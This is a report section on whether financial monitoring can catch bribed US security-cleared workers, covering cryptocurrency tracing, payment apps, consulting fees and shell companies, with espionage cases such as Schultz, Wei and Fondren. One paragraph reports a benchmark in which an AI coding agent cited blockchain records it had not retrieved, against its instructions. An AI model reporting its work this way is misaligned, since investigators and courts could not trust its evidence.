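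A bitcoin owner has to spend each sum they received whole, like a banknote, and usually gets the change back at a new address. If investigators can tell which address received the change, they can also add it to the payer's cluster. The ledger doesn't mark change, so they have to infer it from how wallets typically behave. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) points out that researchers had little reliable data on which payments were change, which made it hard to measure how often such inferences were right. *Increasing the Efficiency of Cryptoasset Investigations by Connecting the Cases* (2023) used co-spending alone to group addresses used in fraud and extortion, because other methods tend to merge addresses that belong to different people.

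Investigators usually get the name behind a cluster of addresses from an exchange, a company that trades cryptocurrency for ordinary money. FinCEN has treated exchanges as money services businesses since 2013, so those serving US customers must verify their customers' identities, keep records and report suspicious transactions. The European Union imposes similar duties. A worker who wants to pay a mortgage with a bribe in bitcoin will generally have to sell the bitcoin first, often through an exchange. *Watch Your Back* (2022) therefore treats a flow of money between a criminal operation and an exchange that checks identities as very useful for finding out who is responsible. Investigators can then subpoena the exchange for the account holder's name.

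### A worked example

Suppose police seize a recruiter's laptop and find the private key for an address, P. The ledger shows that P sent 0.5 bitcoin to address A. Ten days later, someone combined the money at A with 0.3 bitcoin at address B, then sent 0.6 to address C and 0.2 to address D. (The example ignores transaction fees.) Analytics software labels C as belonging to a US exchange. In response to a subpoena, the exchange says it had assigned C to the account of a cleared technician, who had shown a driver's licence when opening it.

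| Finding | Certain or inferred? | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The recruiter controlled P | Inferred from the key on the laptop | Someone else may also have had the key |
| P sent 0.5 bitcoin to A | Certain from the ledger | – |
| A and B had the same owner | Inferred from co-spending | Two people may have made a joint transaction |
| A and B together sent 0.6 to C and 0.2 to D | Certain from the ledger | – |
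| D received the owner's change | Inferred from typical wallet behaviour | D may belong to a second recipient |
| C belonged to the exchange | Inferred from the software's label, then confirmed by the exchange | The label may be wrong, if nobody asks the exchange |
| The exchange had assigned C to an account in the technician's name | Certain once the exchange produces its records | – |
| The technician controlled that account | Inferred from the identity check | Someone may have stolen the technician's identity |
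| The technician owned A when the recruiter paid it | Inferred from the transfer to C | A's owner may have been paying the technician for something else |
| The payment was a bribe | Inferred from evidence outside the ledger | The recruiter may have had an innocent reason to pay |

The link between A and the technician is the easiest to overlook. The ledger records that bitcoin moved from A to C, but not whether the same person owned both. If the technician had sold a used car to one of the recruiter's associates, the transactions could look the same. To rule this out, investigators would need other evidence, such as the key for A on the technician's phone or messages arranging the payment.

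The chance of error also grows with each inference in the chain. If a case relied on three independent inferences, each 90% likely to be right, all three would be right only 73% of the time. That may be enough to decide where to send a subpoena, but not to convict anyone.

### How often is the software right?

To test a tracing tool, researchers need to know who owned the addresses, which criminals rarely disclose. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) used data from three illicit services that police had seized (BestMixer, Hansa Market and Wall Street Market) to check the labels sold by Chainalysis, the largest company in the field. The labels' accuracy ranged from about 25% to 95%, with fewer than 0.5% false positives.

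An investigator can therefore be fairly confident when the software links an address to one of these services, but can't conclude much when it doesn't. In bank-monitoring terms, the yield was high but the detection rate was uneven. Lubbertsen and colleagues also examined a second provider and found it difficult to generalise from their results. All three services handled money for many customers, but a worker who received a few payments would leave far fewer transactions for the software to group.

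False positives are rare in that test but can be serious. If several people build one joint transaction, co-spend analysis will treat them as a single owner unless the software recognises the pattern. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) warns that such errors could lead to false convictions as well as missed ones. *Airdrops and Privacy* (2018) describes a real example in what was then the largest cluster on the Bitcoin ledger. The cluster had belonged to an exchange, Mt. Gox, which for a time let customers import private keys from their own wallets, so customers' personal addresses could appear to belong to the exchange.

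### The Bitcoin Fog trial

The best-known legal challenge to this evidence came in *United States v. Sterlingov*. Prosecutors accused Roman Sterlingov of laundering about $400 million through Bitcoin Fog, a service that pooled customers' bitcoin to hide where it came from. The government's experts relied partly on Reactor, a Chainalysis program that groups addresses. The defence called Reactor "junk science". Jonelle Still, a defence expert from the rival firm CipherTrace, said Chainalysis's attributions were "unverifiable" and noted that no standards body oversees the industry, Fortune (2024) reported.

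Judge Randolph Moss held hearings on whether the evidence was reliable enough for a jury to hear. The judge accepted that nobody had peer-reviewed Reactor and that Chainalysis kept no central record of its error rate, but admitted the evidence anyway. Money Laundering News lists several reasons:

- An FBI analyst testified that exchanges' answers to subpoenas consistently matched Reactor's results.
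- Reactor correctly identified addresses in the government's undercover transactions with Bitcoin Fog, and the analyst confirmed this by tracing the payments by hand.
- A defendant cooperating with the government reviewed a set of grouped addresses and found 99.9146% of them correct.
- Sterlingov's own testimony before the trial agreed with some of the links Reactor had made.

The third item implies about one wrong address in 1,170. This is impressive, but it comes from a single review by someone with a reason to please prosecutors, and it doesn't count addresses that Reactor missed. The subpoena results are more relevant to a bribery case because they test the step that connects an address to a customer. They are still weaker evidence than a published study, because investigators choose which addresses to ask about and the analyst told the court about past experience instead of giving a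 count of hits and misses.

The jury convicted Sterlingov in March 2024, and he was sentenced to 12 and a half years, according to the news site The Rage. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the conviction in September 2026 and found the forensic evidence sufficiently reliable. The jury had also seen forum posts, internet address records and material found in Sterlingov's possession. The case therefore establishes that prosecutors can use tracing alongside other evidence, but it leaves open how a court would treat a case with little evidence besides tracing.

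Secrecy makes independent testing harder. Chainalysis has detailed rules for when it will and won't group an address, but the judge allowed only defence lawyers to see them. According to a passage of the ruling reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, people could use those details to avoid detection. That concern is reasonable, but the restriction leaves outside researchers dependent on seized records like those in *Ghost Clusters*.

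### Where the trail weakens

Privacy coins such as Monero hide the amounts and parties on their ledgers. Investigators can't use co-spend analysis as they do with Bitcoin, because they can't see which addresses spent together. They have to rely more on seized devices, messages and the records of any exchange that handled the money.

Mixing services weaken the trail by combining many customers' money before paying it out, so the ledger no longer shows whose deposit funded which payment. An investigator who compares amounts and times may find many possible matches. In *Beyond the Blend*, de Haan (2025) used machine learning and a mixer's own records to look for links between customers' activity before and after mixing. Miedema, Lubbertsen and colleagues note in *Mixed Signals* that centralised mixers collect identifying information without telling customers how long they will keep it. If police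 seize a mixer, they may be able to use its records to recover links that the public ledger doesn't show.

A transfer between blockchains splits the evidence across two or more ledgers. One may show bitcoin leaving and another a different currency arriving, and investigators have to match the two. *LOCARD* (2026) describes an AI system that plans and carries out such traces. The paper comes with more than 151,500 records of transfers among four blockchains. The true matches are known, so developers can use the records to measure how often a tool matches transfers correctly.

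AI tools can do much of this laborious work, but they may overstate their evidence. *ABF-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on blockchain investigations. In 29 of 31 runs, Anthropic's Claude Code cited records it had not retrieved, even though the instructions for every task prohibited this. OpenAI's Codex did so in only two of its 31 runs. Many of the records Claude Code cited supported its account of where the money went, so it was often right without having checked. An investigator might accept unchecked citations in a lead, but a court or an adjudicator should not accept them as proof.

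Even a perfect trace may end at an address whose owner is unknown. ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, reports that traces often stop at shops that exchange cryptocurrency for cash, because police don't know who owns the addresses those shops use. Such a trace may still show when a known recruiter paid and how much, which could help if investigators later find a suspect by other means.

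### Why tracing doesn't help the automated checks much

All of these methods need a starting point, such as a seized laptop, a suspect's phone or an address from an informant. Investigators can then trace payments in ways that would be hard with cash. If they identify a foreign intelligence service's wallet, they can look at every address it has paid and may find several corrupt workers at once. If they already suspect a worker, they can compare the dates of cryptocurrency deposits with those of meetings or thefts, as investigators did with Ames's bank deposits.

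Continuous vetting has a list of people but not their cryptocurrency addresses, so adding a tracing program would not show which transactions to examine. The government could require workers to declare their addresses, but a corrupt worker would have a reason to leave one out. Owning cryptocurrency is also a poor warning sign, as debt is, because almost all owners are ordinary investors.

**Reports from exchanges.** An exchange knows its customers' names and can see their deposits, so it can connect the ledger to a person before any investigation begins. Many exchanges use analytics software to check whether deposits come from addresses linked to crime or sanctions. If an exchange files a suspicious activity report on a cleared worker, the vetting system can find it by the worker's name, as it would a report from a bank.

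This screening depends on someone having already linked the payer to wrongdoing, or on the payment being unusual for that customer. An exchange may see nothing suspicious about a few thousand dollars from an address with no criminal history. The worker's bank may then see only a transfer from a well-known exchange, which could easily be profit from an old investment. However, investigators can check that explanation much more easily than they could check Ames's story about family money. A worker who says they bought bitcoin in 2015 should be able to produce a purchase record, and the ledger will show when the coins reached the address.

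**Tax reporting.** US exchanges and some other brokers must report customers' sales of digital assets to the IRS on Form 1099-DA. The requirement covers sales from January 2025 onwards, and from 2026 brokers must also report what customers paid for many of the assets. If the technician in the example sold the 0.6 bitcoin, the exchange would report the proceeds. The form would not show who had sent the technician the bitcoin or why, and the exchange would not file one if the technician kept the bitcoin.

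The new form helps tax collectors more than vetting officials, because section 6103 of the tax code keeps vetting officials from routinely seeing these forms, as it does with tax returns. Criminal investigators could later get a form with a court order and use it to show that a worker had sold far more cryptocurrency than their known income could have bought.

SEAD 3, the 2017 directive on what cleared workers must report, requires people with top secret access to report unusual gains of $10,000 or more, which would include gains in cryptocurrency. DCSA's guidance for contractors also covers wallets hosted by foreign exchanges and currencies backed by foreign states, but workers have no general duty to report an ordinary bitcoin holding at a US exchange. A bribed worker is unlikely to report the bribe, but an agency that discovers an undeclared gain can act on the failure to report it without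 first proving where the money came from.

### Jonathan Toebbe

Toebbe was a US Navy nuclear engineer with a security clearance and access to restricted information about submarine reactors. On April 1, 2020, he sent a package to a foreign government, according to CBS News' *Navy nuclear engineer and wife arrested for trying to sell submarine secrets*. It held Navy documents, a memory card and a letter saying the offer was not a hoax, according to Good Morning America's *US Navy engineer and wife allegedly tried to sell nuclear submarine secrets*. The FBI obtained the package, but its complaint did not explain how.

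An undercover FBI agent then posed as a representative of that country. For almost a year, Toebbe, with help from his wife, Diana, sold the agent information about the design of nuclear-powered warships, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Nuclear Engineer and Spouse Arrested on Espionage-Related Charges*. The couple received $100,000 in Monero before their arrest in October 2021, according to CoinDesk's *US Nuclear Engineer, Wife Charged Over Sale of Naval Secrets for Crypto* (2021). Both later pleaded guilty.

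The FBI made the payments itself and did not have to trace them, so the case does not show whether investigators can trace Monero. If the foreign government had accepted the offer and kept the package secret, the FBI would have had neither the letter nor a record of the payments. A bank or an exchange might then have given the first warning, but only once the couple began to convert or spend the money.

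### Peter Williams

Williams was the general manager of Trenchant, a division of the defence contractor L3Harris that develops software for breaking into phones and computers. Over three years from 2022, he stole at least eight components meant only for the US government and its allies and sold them to a Russian broker. He pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets* (2026) reports that his employer lost an estimated $35 million.

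Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* says Williams admitted receiving millions of dollars in cryptocurrency, whereas Lawfare gives his reported gain as $1.3 million, the same amount the court ordered him to forfeit. The larger figure may include money the broker had promised but not yet paid. Williams also had to give up cryptocurrency, a house and luxury goods. His spending on the house and goods resembles Ames's, although an executive's salary would have made some of it easier to explain.

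It is less clear what first exposed Williams, so we can't tell from his case whether a financial check would have caught him before someone noticed the theft. He also may not have been subject to those checks, because he is Australian and the US normally grants clearances only to its own citizens.

The Treasury sanctioned the broker, Operation Zero, and its owner on the day of the sentence. Exchanges that serve US customers must not deal with sanctioned parties, and many screen deposits for addresses linked to them. If investigators know some of the broker's addresses, an exchange is now more likely to notice another insider paid from one of them. This screening helps only after investigators have identified the payer in at least one case.

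### Other prosecutions in 2026

Two other insiders pleaded guilty in 2026, with no public sign that either case involved cryptocurrency. Nathan Laatsch, a Defense Intelligence Agency employee, admitted trying to share classified information with a foreign government. He was reportedly unhappy with the Trump administration, and the FBI intercepted the material by arranging a secret drop-off, according to DiMolfetta's *Intelligence agency employee pleads guilty to trying to share classified info* (2026). Abraham Lemma, a former IT contractor at three federal agencies, pleaded guilty in November to conspiring to spy for Ethiopia, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia* (2026).

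The Toebbe and Williams cases, by contrast, show that people with valuable access will accept cryptocurrency, in far larger sums than most of the recent spies in Herbig's data received.

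## Would small payments through apps and freelance platforms be noticed?

Continuous vetting would probably miss a bribe of a few hundred or a few thousand dollars a month sent through a payment app. Payment companies know a lot about such transfers, but little of that information reaches vetting officials. Between 2021 and 2024, four American servicemen each took about $12,000 to $42,000 from people in China, often in sums that resembled side income. In announcing the cases, the Justice Department did not say that a payment had first alerted investigators to any of them.

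### What the companies know

The company behind a payment app such as PayPal or Venmo knows the name on each account, the bank account or card linked to it, and which other accounts have sent it money. The company usually also records the device and internet address used for each payment. The customer's bank may see only a transfer from the app, because the payer's money went into the customer's app balance first. Zelle, which US banks own, instead moves money directly between US bank accounts, so the banks hold the records and have to spot anything suspicious.

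A freelance marketplace, where clients hire people online for short jobs, can have much more information. Its records may include the job description, the messages, the finished work and the names of other people the same client has hired. The records stop if the client and freelancer move their conversation elsewhere. AI agents can also hire people through these marketplaces, as a later section discusses.

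Payment apps generally count as money services businesses, so they must report suspicious transactions of $2,000 or more to FinCEN. A marketplace may have no such duty if a separate company handles its payments. Tax forms go to the IRS, which section 6103 of the tax code bars from sharing them with vetting officials. Messages normally stay with the company unless investigators obtain a warrant or other legal order.

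A suspicious activity report is the only routine way for information from an app to reach a vetting official. An analyst at the app has to find the payment odd first, and often knows less about the customer than a bank's analyst would. Without knowing the customer's job or salary, the analyst can't easily tell whether an extra $700 a month is unusual.

### Tax forms after the 2025 law

Payment apps and online marketplaces use Form 1099-K to report what people earn from selling goods or services. A 2021 law would have required a form for anyone who received more than $600 in a year. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 restored the older threshold, under which a company must file only if a person receives more than $20,000 in more than 200 transactions (IRS, 2025). PayPal's *Current Form 1099-K Reporting Thresholds 2025 Update* (2025) applies both tests to a calendar year. Money sent between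 friends and relatives doesn't count, according to the IRS's *Form 1099-K FAQs* (2025).

A business that pays a contractor directly reports the payments on a different form, 1099-NEC. The 2025 law raised the reporting threshold for that form from $600 to $2,000 a year for payments made from 2026. A foreign recruiter posing as a client is unlikely to file one. The worker owes tax on the income whether or not anyone files a form.

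The higher thresholds matter more to criminal investigators than to vetting officials, who had no routine access to the forms anyway.

### Three servicemen with modest extra incomes

Korbein Schultz, an Army intelligence analyst, had just received a top secret clearance when a client contacted him through a freelance work platform. According to the Department of Justice, the client posed as a geopolitical consulting firm and asked for analyses of US military capabilities, particularly about Taiwan and the war in Ukraine. The requests became more specific, and the client began to press for technical manuals and other nonpublic material. Schultz sent at least 92 sensitive documents and received about $42,000 before his arrest in March 2024. A judge sentenced him to 84 months in prison.

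If a bank had asked Schultz about the early payments, he could have truthfully said he was doing freelance analysis. He averaged about $1,900 a month, which is what someone would earn working 20 hours a week at $22 an hour.

Jinchao Wei, a sailor on the amphibious assault ship Essex, met his handler on social media in February 2022. The handler was a Chinese intelligence officer who claimed to be a naval enthusiast working for a state shipbuilder. Wei told a friend in the Navy that the man had offered him $500 and that this was obviously espionage. The friend suggested deleting the contact, but the next day Wei switched to another encrypted app and began spying. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to More Than 16 Years for Spying*, he earned more than $12,000 over 18 months through an online payment method. To get paid, he sent his handler handwritten receipts,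 which prosecutors later showed to the jury.

Another sailor, Wenheng Zhao, took at least $14,866 in 14 payments between August 2021 and May 2023, averaging just over $1,000 each. Atlas News (2024) reported that his handler posed as a maritime economic researcher. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to More Than 2 Years in Prison* credits the IRS's criminal investigators with "substantial assistance". Financial records probably helped the case at some stage, but investigators may have examined them only after the FBI suspected him.

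The table compares the three men with Jian Zhao, an Army sergeant whose payments came in a shorter burst.

| Person | Known payments | Period | Average per month | How contact began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbein Schultz | About $42,000 | May 2022 to March 2024 | $1,900 | Freelance platform |
| Jinchao Wei | More than $12,000 | 18 months to August 2023 | $670 | Social media |
| Wenheng Zhao | At least $14,866 | August 2021 to May 2023 | $700 | Approach by a supposed researcher |
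| Jian Zhao | At least $15,000 | August to December 2024 | $3,300 | Recruitment by a former soldier |

Someone who tutored for four hours a week at $40 an hour would make about $690 a month, roughly as much as either sailor. If a tenth of the 3.8 million people in continuous vetting have some side income, a check that flagged all side income would raise alerts on 380,000 people. All four men took enough in bribes to fall in the best-paid quarter of the recent spies in Herbig's data.

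All four also took more than $10,000 in total, which is the threshold in two of the reporting rules, but neither rule fits these cases well. Currency transaction reports cover only cash. SEAD 3's examples of an unusual gain are inheritances and winnings, which suggests it means lump sums rather than instalments. It also would not have required Jian Zhao, who was cleared only to the secret level, to report such a gain.

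### Jian Zhao's eight payments

Jian Zhao was a supply sergeant at Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington state, responsible for more than $55 million of Army property. The Department of Justice's indictment, *United States v. Jian Zhao* (2025), lists eight payments of between $500 and $2,500 from August 3 to December 19, 2024. Zhao haggled over prices with a contact in China, and they agreed on $10,000 for 20 government hard drives, some marked secret. The buyer later deducted $500 because one drive was missing and three were corrupted. The price of about $500 a drive bore little relation to the damage the contents could have done.

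Six of the eight payments were for $2,000 or more, so a payment app that found them suspicious would have had to report them. None reached the $5,000 threshold for banks, but banks must add related transactions together, and Zhao received two payments of $2,500 within four days in August. But either kind of firm would have had difficulty recognising that the money was suspicious.

The indictment describes what Zhao did in his office on Sunday, October 27, 2024, in enough detail to suggest that a camera was recording him. He left the room, came back with two documents and scanned one of them page by page with his phone. By then he had received $8,500 of the $15,000. If investigators had put the camera there, they suspected him more than four months before his arrest. The indictment doesn't explain what made them suspect him.

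Zhao pleaded guilty on November 23, 2026, to conspiring to gather and transfer national defence information (Department of Justice, *Active-Duty U.S. Army Sergeant Pleads Guilty in Conspiracy to Gather and Transfer*, 2026). Zhao agreed to forfeit $17,500 in proceeds and give up any claim to about $30,000 in cash that agents had seized (Hoffman, *US Army sergeant pleads guilty in plot to sell military secrets*, 2026). The agreement treats the two sums separately, so the cash may not all have come from bribes.

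The plea covers a longer conspiracy than the indictment, from November 2021 to March 2025. Over those 40 months, $17,500 averages only about $440 a month. Software that compared each month with the last would have been more likely to detect the burst of payments in late 2024 than software that looked at yearly totals.

### The man who handled the money

KIRO 7's *JBLM soldier pleads guilty to conspiring to send sensitive U.S. military information* (2026) reports that Ruoyu Duan, a former soldier in Oregon, recruited Zhao and other serving personnel and helped arrange payments from buyers in China. Duan has also pleaded guilty. Task & Purpose's *Arrested soldier texted Chinese spy* reports that, according to prosecutors, he received $38,500 from two PayPal accounts based in China and $14,600 through Zelle.

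PayPal was well placed to notice that pattern because it could see both the American customer and the accounts in China. But Duan had left the Army in 2017, so vetting officials had no reason to search for reports about him. Prosecutors also alleged that Duan paid a serving officer, Li Tian, $1,500 for a white paper on commercial property. To Tian's bank or payment app, this would have looked like an ordinary payment from another American, with no sign of the money from China.

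### Rules on outside work

Cleared workers can usually take second jobs, although agencies and military commanders may require them to get permission. Guideline L of SEAD 4 treats outside work as a security concern if it is for a foreign government, person or organisation. It also covers work for anyone, foreign or American, who analyses or publishes material on intelligence, defence, foreign affairs or protected technology. Failing to report an outside activity when required is a separate concern.

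These rules suit the Schultz case better than any financial threshold. Under Guideline L, delivering food at weekends would raise no concern, but paid analysis of US military planning for an unknown consulting firm would, even before Schultz passed on a restricted document. Schultz also had a duty to report attempts by unauthorised people to obtain sensitive information, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Army Intelligence Analyst Pleads Guilty to Charges of Conspiracy*.

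An agency mostly learns about a side job from the worker. None of the seven categories of data in the automated checks covers accounts on freelance platforms. Security staff get an early warning if an honest worker reports a strange new client, but relying on these reports is a weakness because a worker who has decided to keep the client can say nothing.

### Recruits hired online in Europe and Israel

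Since 2024, Russian and Iranian intelligence services have hired many strangers over Telegram and other messaging apps for small paid tasks. In Europe, Russian handlers have hired people to spray graffiti, photograph military sites and commit arson. Dylan Earl, a young British man, took instructions over Telegram from Russia's Wagner mercenary group and organised a fire in March 2024 at an east London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. In Israel, the security service Shin Bet has announced a series of arrests of people whom Iranian handlers recruited online. Many began with graffiti or posters and went on to photograph military bases, and handlers asked some to kill.

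The London investigation began with a building fire, so police could look for the people who had been there and then read the messages on their phones. Shin Bet seldom explains what first led it to a suspect, so it is unclear how often payments have exposed Iran's recruits.

Most of these people had no security clearance, and their tasks were often visible to anyone nearby. A cleared worker who copies a file or changes a network setting may leave no obvious sign of a crime, so the way police caught the arsonists gives only limited reassurance that such a worker would be caught. The way the recruits were drawn in is more relevant to cleared workers. Like Schultz's client, the handlers in the Israeli cases often began with an easy task and asked for more once the recruit had accepted money.

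A handler who hires strangers for graffiti can lose most of them and carry on. Approaching cleared workers this way is riskier, because they are trained to recognise recruiters and one report may expose the whole effort. But training does not always stop them from taking money. Wei had recently had this training and recognised the recruitment attempt, but took the money anyway.

### Clues that only a platform can see

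A freelance platform's best evidence is the work that clients request. A bank that saw Schultz's payments would have known only the amounts and perhaps the payer. If he and his client had kept talking on the platform, it could have seen the requests move from general analysis to restricted manuals. A platform could also notice one client hiring several soldiers, or several supposed clients using the same device. Those patterns have fewer innocent explanations than an extra $700 a month.

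Platforms, however, have little reason to look for these payments. They have no general duty to search for espionage, and they don't know which freelancers have clearances unless the freelancers mention it in their profiles. Recruiters can also move the conversation elsewhere after the first few messages. Wei and both Zhaos communicated with their contacts through encrypted services, so a freelance site or payment app could not have read the messages.

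Matching platform accounts to cleared workers would create security and privacy risks. If the government gave the platforms a list of cleared workers, anyone who stole it would know whom to approach. If the platforms gave their records to the government, officials would hold the work messages of millions of people who have nothing to do with national security.

Platform records are more useful once investigators have identified a recruiter. With a legal order, they could ask the freelance site who else had heard from the client that hired Schultz and which other client accounts had used the same device. The answers could identify workers who had not yet taken any money.

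## Can a bribe paid as a consulting fee or through a company be recognised?

Vetting officials can sometimes recognise such a bribe, but rarely from the payment itself. A consulting fee gives the worker an innocent explanation for the money, so officials can learn more from who wants the work, what they could do with it, and whether their questions match the secrets the worker can access. James Fondren, a Pentagon official, sold papers to a friend for years through a consultancy he ran from home. Investigators seem to have found him through a wider spy case rather than through his income.

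### A payment with an explanation

A fee that the worker declares and pays tax on looks like lawful income, so it is unlikely to count as unexplained affluence. Suppose a cleared analyst receives $2,000 from a research firm for a report on Pacific shipping. If the bank asks, the analyst can produce a contract, an invoice and the report, all of which may be genuine even if the firm is a front for an intelligence service.

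The size of the fee may not reveal a bribe either. If the report took 40 hours, a $2,000 fee paid the analyst $50 an hour, which is a believable rate for an expert. A fee of $50,000 for the same report would be suspicious, but a corrupt client doesn't need to overpay by that much.

An official therefore has to look at the work the client paid for. A client who asks about whatever the worker has access to may be after secrets, but honest clients also hire a Pacific specialist to write about the Pacific. The questions are more suspicious if they change when the worker's access changes, or if public sources could not answer them.

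### James Fondren's only client

Fondren retired from the Air Force as a lieutenant colonel in 1996 and began working as a consultant a year or two later. His only client was Tai Shen Kuo, according to Faber's (2011) appeals court opinion in *United States of America v. James Wilbur Fondren, Jr*. Kuo, a naturalised American from Taiwan, owned a restaurant in Louisiana and had business interests in China. In China he had met Lin Hong, a Chinese government official who began to cultivate him as a source.

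Lin chose topics, and Kuo commissioned "opinion papers" on them from Fondren. Kuo described Lin as a researcher at an academic institution in Hong Kong, but added that Lin would pass Fondren's ideas on to the government in Beijing. In 1999 Fondren met Lin on a trip to China that Lin paid for. The two exchanged more than 40 emails between then and November 2000, according to the Department of Justice.

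In August 2001 Fondren returned to the Pentagon as a civilian in the liaison office of the military's Pacific Command and regained a top secret clearance. He stopped dealing directly with Lin but kept writing for Kuo. On Lin's instructions, Kuo now said he was collecting information for a Taiwanese general, because he and Lin thought Fondren would give more to Taiwan than to China.

Before Fondren took the Pentagon job, Kuo paid him by cheque and Fondren reported the income on his tax return. Afterwards Kuo paid only in cash, and Fondren stopped declaring it. The fees therefore left much less of a record once Fondren had secrets to sell. Even an official who could read his tax returns might have assumed that he had given up consulting for a full-time job.

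Fondren received small sums for his papers. Herbig, relying on press reports, counts 30 papers between 1997 and 2008 at $800 to $1,500 each. That would total $24,000 to $45,000, or roughly $200 to $350 a month, less than either of the sailors in the previous section earned. The Department of Justice's *Defense Department Official Charged with Espionage Conspiracy* (2009) gives lower prices, $350 to $800, for papers sold from November 2004 onwards, and alleges that eight of them contained classified information. At those prices, Fondren earned at most $6,400 from those eight.

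Kuo testified that Fondren's pay rose with the apparent sensitivity of the documents he supplied. If so, comparing the individual fees with the documents would have revealed more than the total paid. But Kuo had a reason to help prosecutors. A court later cut his sentence from 188 months to five years, partly because he had cooperated against Fondren.

### How the FBI built the case

According to Herbig, the FBI discovered Kuo's network through another investigation. Agents secretly searched the home of Chi Mak, an engineer at a California defence contractor who had passed information to China for decades, and found the names of Kuo and his Chinese contact in address books. Agents then followed Kuo and tapped his phone and email. They also identified Yu Xin Kang, who carried material from Kuo to the contact in China, and Gregg Bergersen, Kuo's other source in the Defense Department.

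The lead FBI agent testified at trial that the bureau began investigating Fondren in November 2005. It recorded him talking to Kuo in March 2007, and agents interviewed him on a pretext that August. He talked freely about Kuo's contacts in Taiwan and China but never mentioned the papers, and two days later he emailed Kuo about the agents' visit. The trial evidence contradicts Herbig's account, in which the FBI looked into Fondren only after it arrested Kuo at Fondren's house in February 2008.

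The evidence that convicted Fondren of passing secrets concerned a single paper:

- On September 22, 2007, Kuo telephoned to ask for several papers, including one on meetings between Pacific Command and China.
- On October 29, Fondren opened a classified report at work and copied passages about the agenda for such a meeting.
- On November 3, he emailed Kuo a paper that included those passages.

In this case, the paper's topic plainly depended on Fondren's access. To prove this, prosecutors needed evidence of the phone call, records from his work computer and the paper itself, and a bank statement would have added little.

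The jury convicted Fondren of passing that paper, which contained information classified at the lowest level, and of lying twice to the FBI. It acquitted him on two other counts of passing classified information, and the judge dismissed charges that he had conspired with or helped a foreign agent. He was sentenced to 36 months in prison.

On appeal, Fondren argued that prosecutors had not shown he knew he was dealing with a foreign agent, since the Taiwanese general did not exist. The court rejected this, ruling that prosecutors had to show only that he had reason to believe the information was going to an agent of some foreign government, even if he was wrong about which one. A worker who sells secrets through a supposed consultancy can therefore be prosecuted even if the client lied about who was buying.

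### Dickson Yeo's borrowed company name

Kuo was a real businessman whom Fondren knew personally. Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean also known as Dickson Yeo, used a fake company to find people he had never met. He worked for Chinese intelligence from around 2015 until November 2019, according to Axios' *Singaporean national pleads guilty to serving as Chinese government agent* (2020).

In 2018 Yeo created a consulting company with the same name as a prominent American firm and advertised jobs. The Department of Justice's *Singaporean National Sentenced to 14 Months in Prison* reports that 90% of the résumés he received came from US military and government personnel with security clearances. He passed the ones that interested him to a Chinese intelligence operative. He also searched a professional networking site, which ClearanceJobs identifies as LinkedIn, for people likely to have valuable access,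 and looked for weaknesses such as money trouble or unhappiness at work. He paid some of his targets to write reports, supposedly for clients in Asia.

A quick online search for the borrowed name would have misled a worker, because it would have turned up a well-known firm. It might have misled a bank analyst or a vetting official in the same way. Calling the real firm to ask whether it employed Yeo would have been a better test. The unnamed clients were another clue, because a writer who does not know who will read a report cannot judge why the readers want it.

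Recruiters still use similar methods. Kyzer (2026), in *The next counterintelligence threat may be hiding in federal hiring*, warned in October that foreign adversaries were exploiting résumés, recruiting and professional relationships to seek sensitive information. The client in the Schultz case had also posed as a consulting firm.

### What company records can show

A recruiter can also pay through a shell company, which has little or no business of its own and exists mainly to hold or move money. The worker's bank then sees the company's name instead of the recruiter's. Three kinds of record might help investigators find out who owns or controls the company.

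Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to stop criminals from hiding behind anonymous companies. According to Sidley's *U.S. FinCEN Issues Final Rule Ending Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirement*, the act required companies operating in the United States to tell FinCEN who really owned or controlled them, and FinCEN kept the answers in a non-public database. National security and law enforcement agencies could request the data.

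In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all companies formed in the United States from reporting their beneficial owners. That left only about 20,000 foreign companies subject to the rule, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. Those companies no longer have to report their American owners. The Treasury Department's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced in August that the exemption was permanent and that FinCEN would delete the information Americans had already reported.

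Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued to challenge the exemption on October 27, 2026, arguing that FinCEN had in effect rewritten the Act, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*. They also oppose the deletion. A federal appeals court had earlier upheld the Act, according to JD Supra's *The Eleventh Circuit Upholds the CTA, But the Compliance Picture Remains Unsettled*, but that ruling did not remove the exemption. New York has its own ownership law, though it covers less than its drafters first intended (Pillsbury, 2026).

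A vetting official could have used the database to check who owns a company that pays a worker and whether the worker owns a company. A foreign intelligence service would hardly have reported its ownership truthfully, but a false report could later have been used as evidence. Searching for the worker's name might have turned up an undeclared business, and with it money that the automated checks can miss.

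That benefit was only potential, because ownership reports were never among ODNI's seven categories of data. The reports would not have exposed Fondren anyway, since Kuo paid him in cash.

**Bank checks on business customers.** Banks generally have to identify the main owners of companies that open accounts, but the bank that checks the paying company is the company's own, which may be abroad. If that bank reports the company to FinCEN as suspicious, the report may not name the worker, in which case a search by the worker's name would not find it. The worker's bank may know only the company's name and the amount it sent.

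**Foreign-agent registration.** A 1938 law requires many people who represent foreign interests in the United States to register with the Justice Department, which publishes the register. A separate criminal law requires agents of foreign governments to notify the attorney general, and Yeo pleaded guilty to breaking it. An official can check the public register for a client that a worker has declared. A match would be worth asking about, but the absence of one means little because a spy would not register.

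These laws are more useful after an arrest. Herbig suggests that prosecutors may add a foreign-agent charge to an espionage case because it is easier to prove, although it carries less prison time. It is not always easy to prove, though, and the judge in Fondren's case dismissed charges of this kind.

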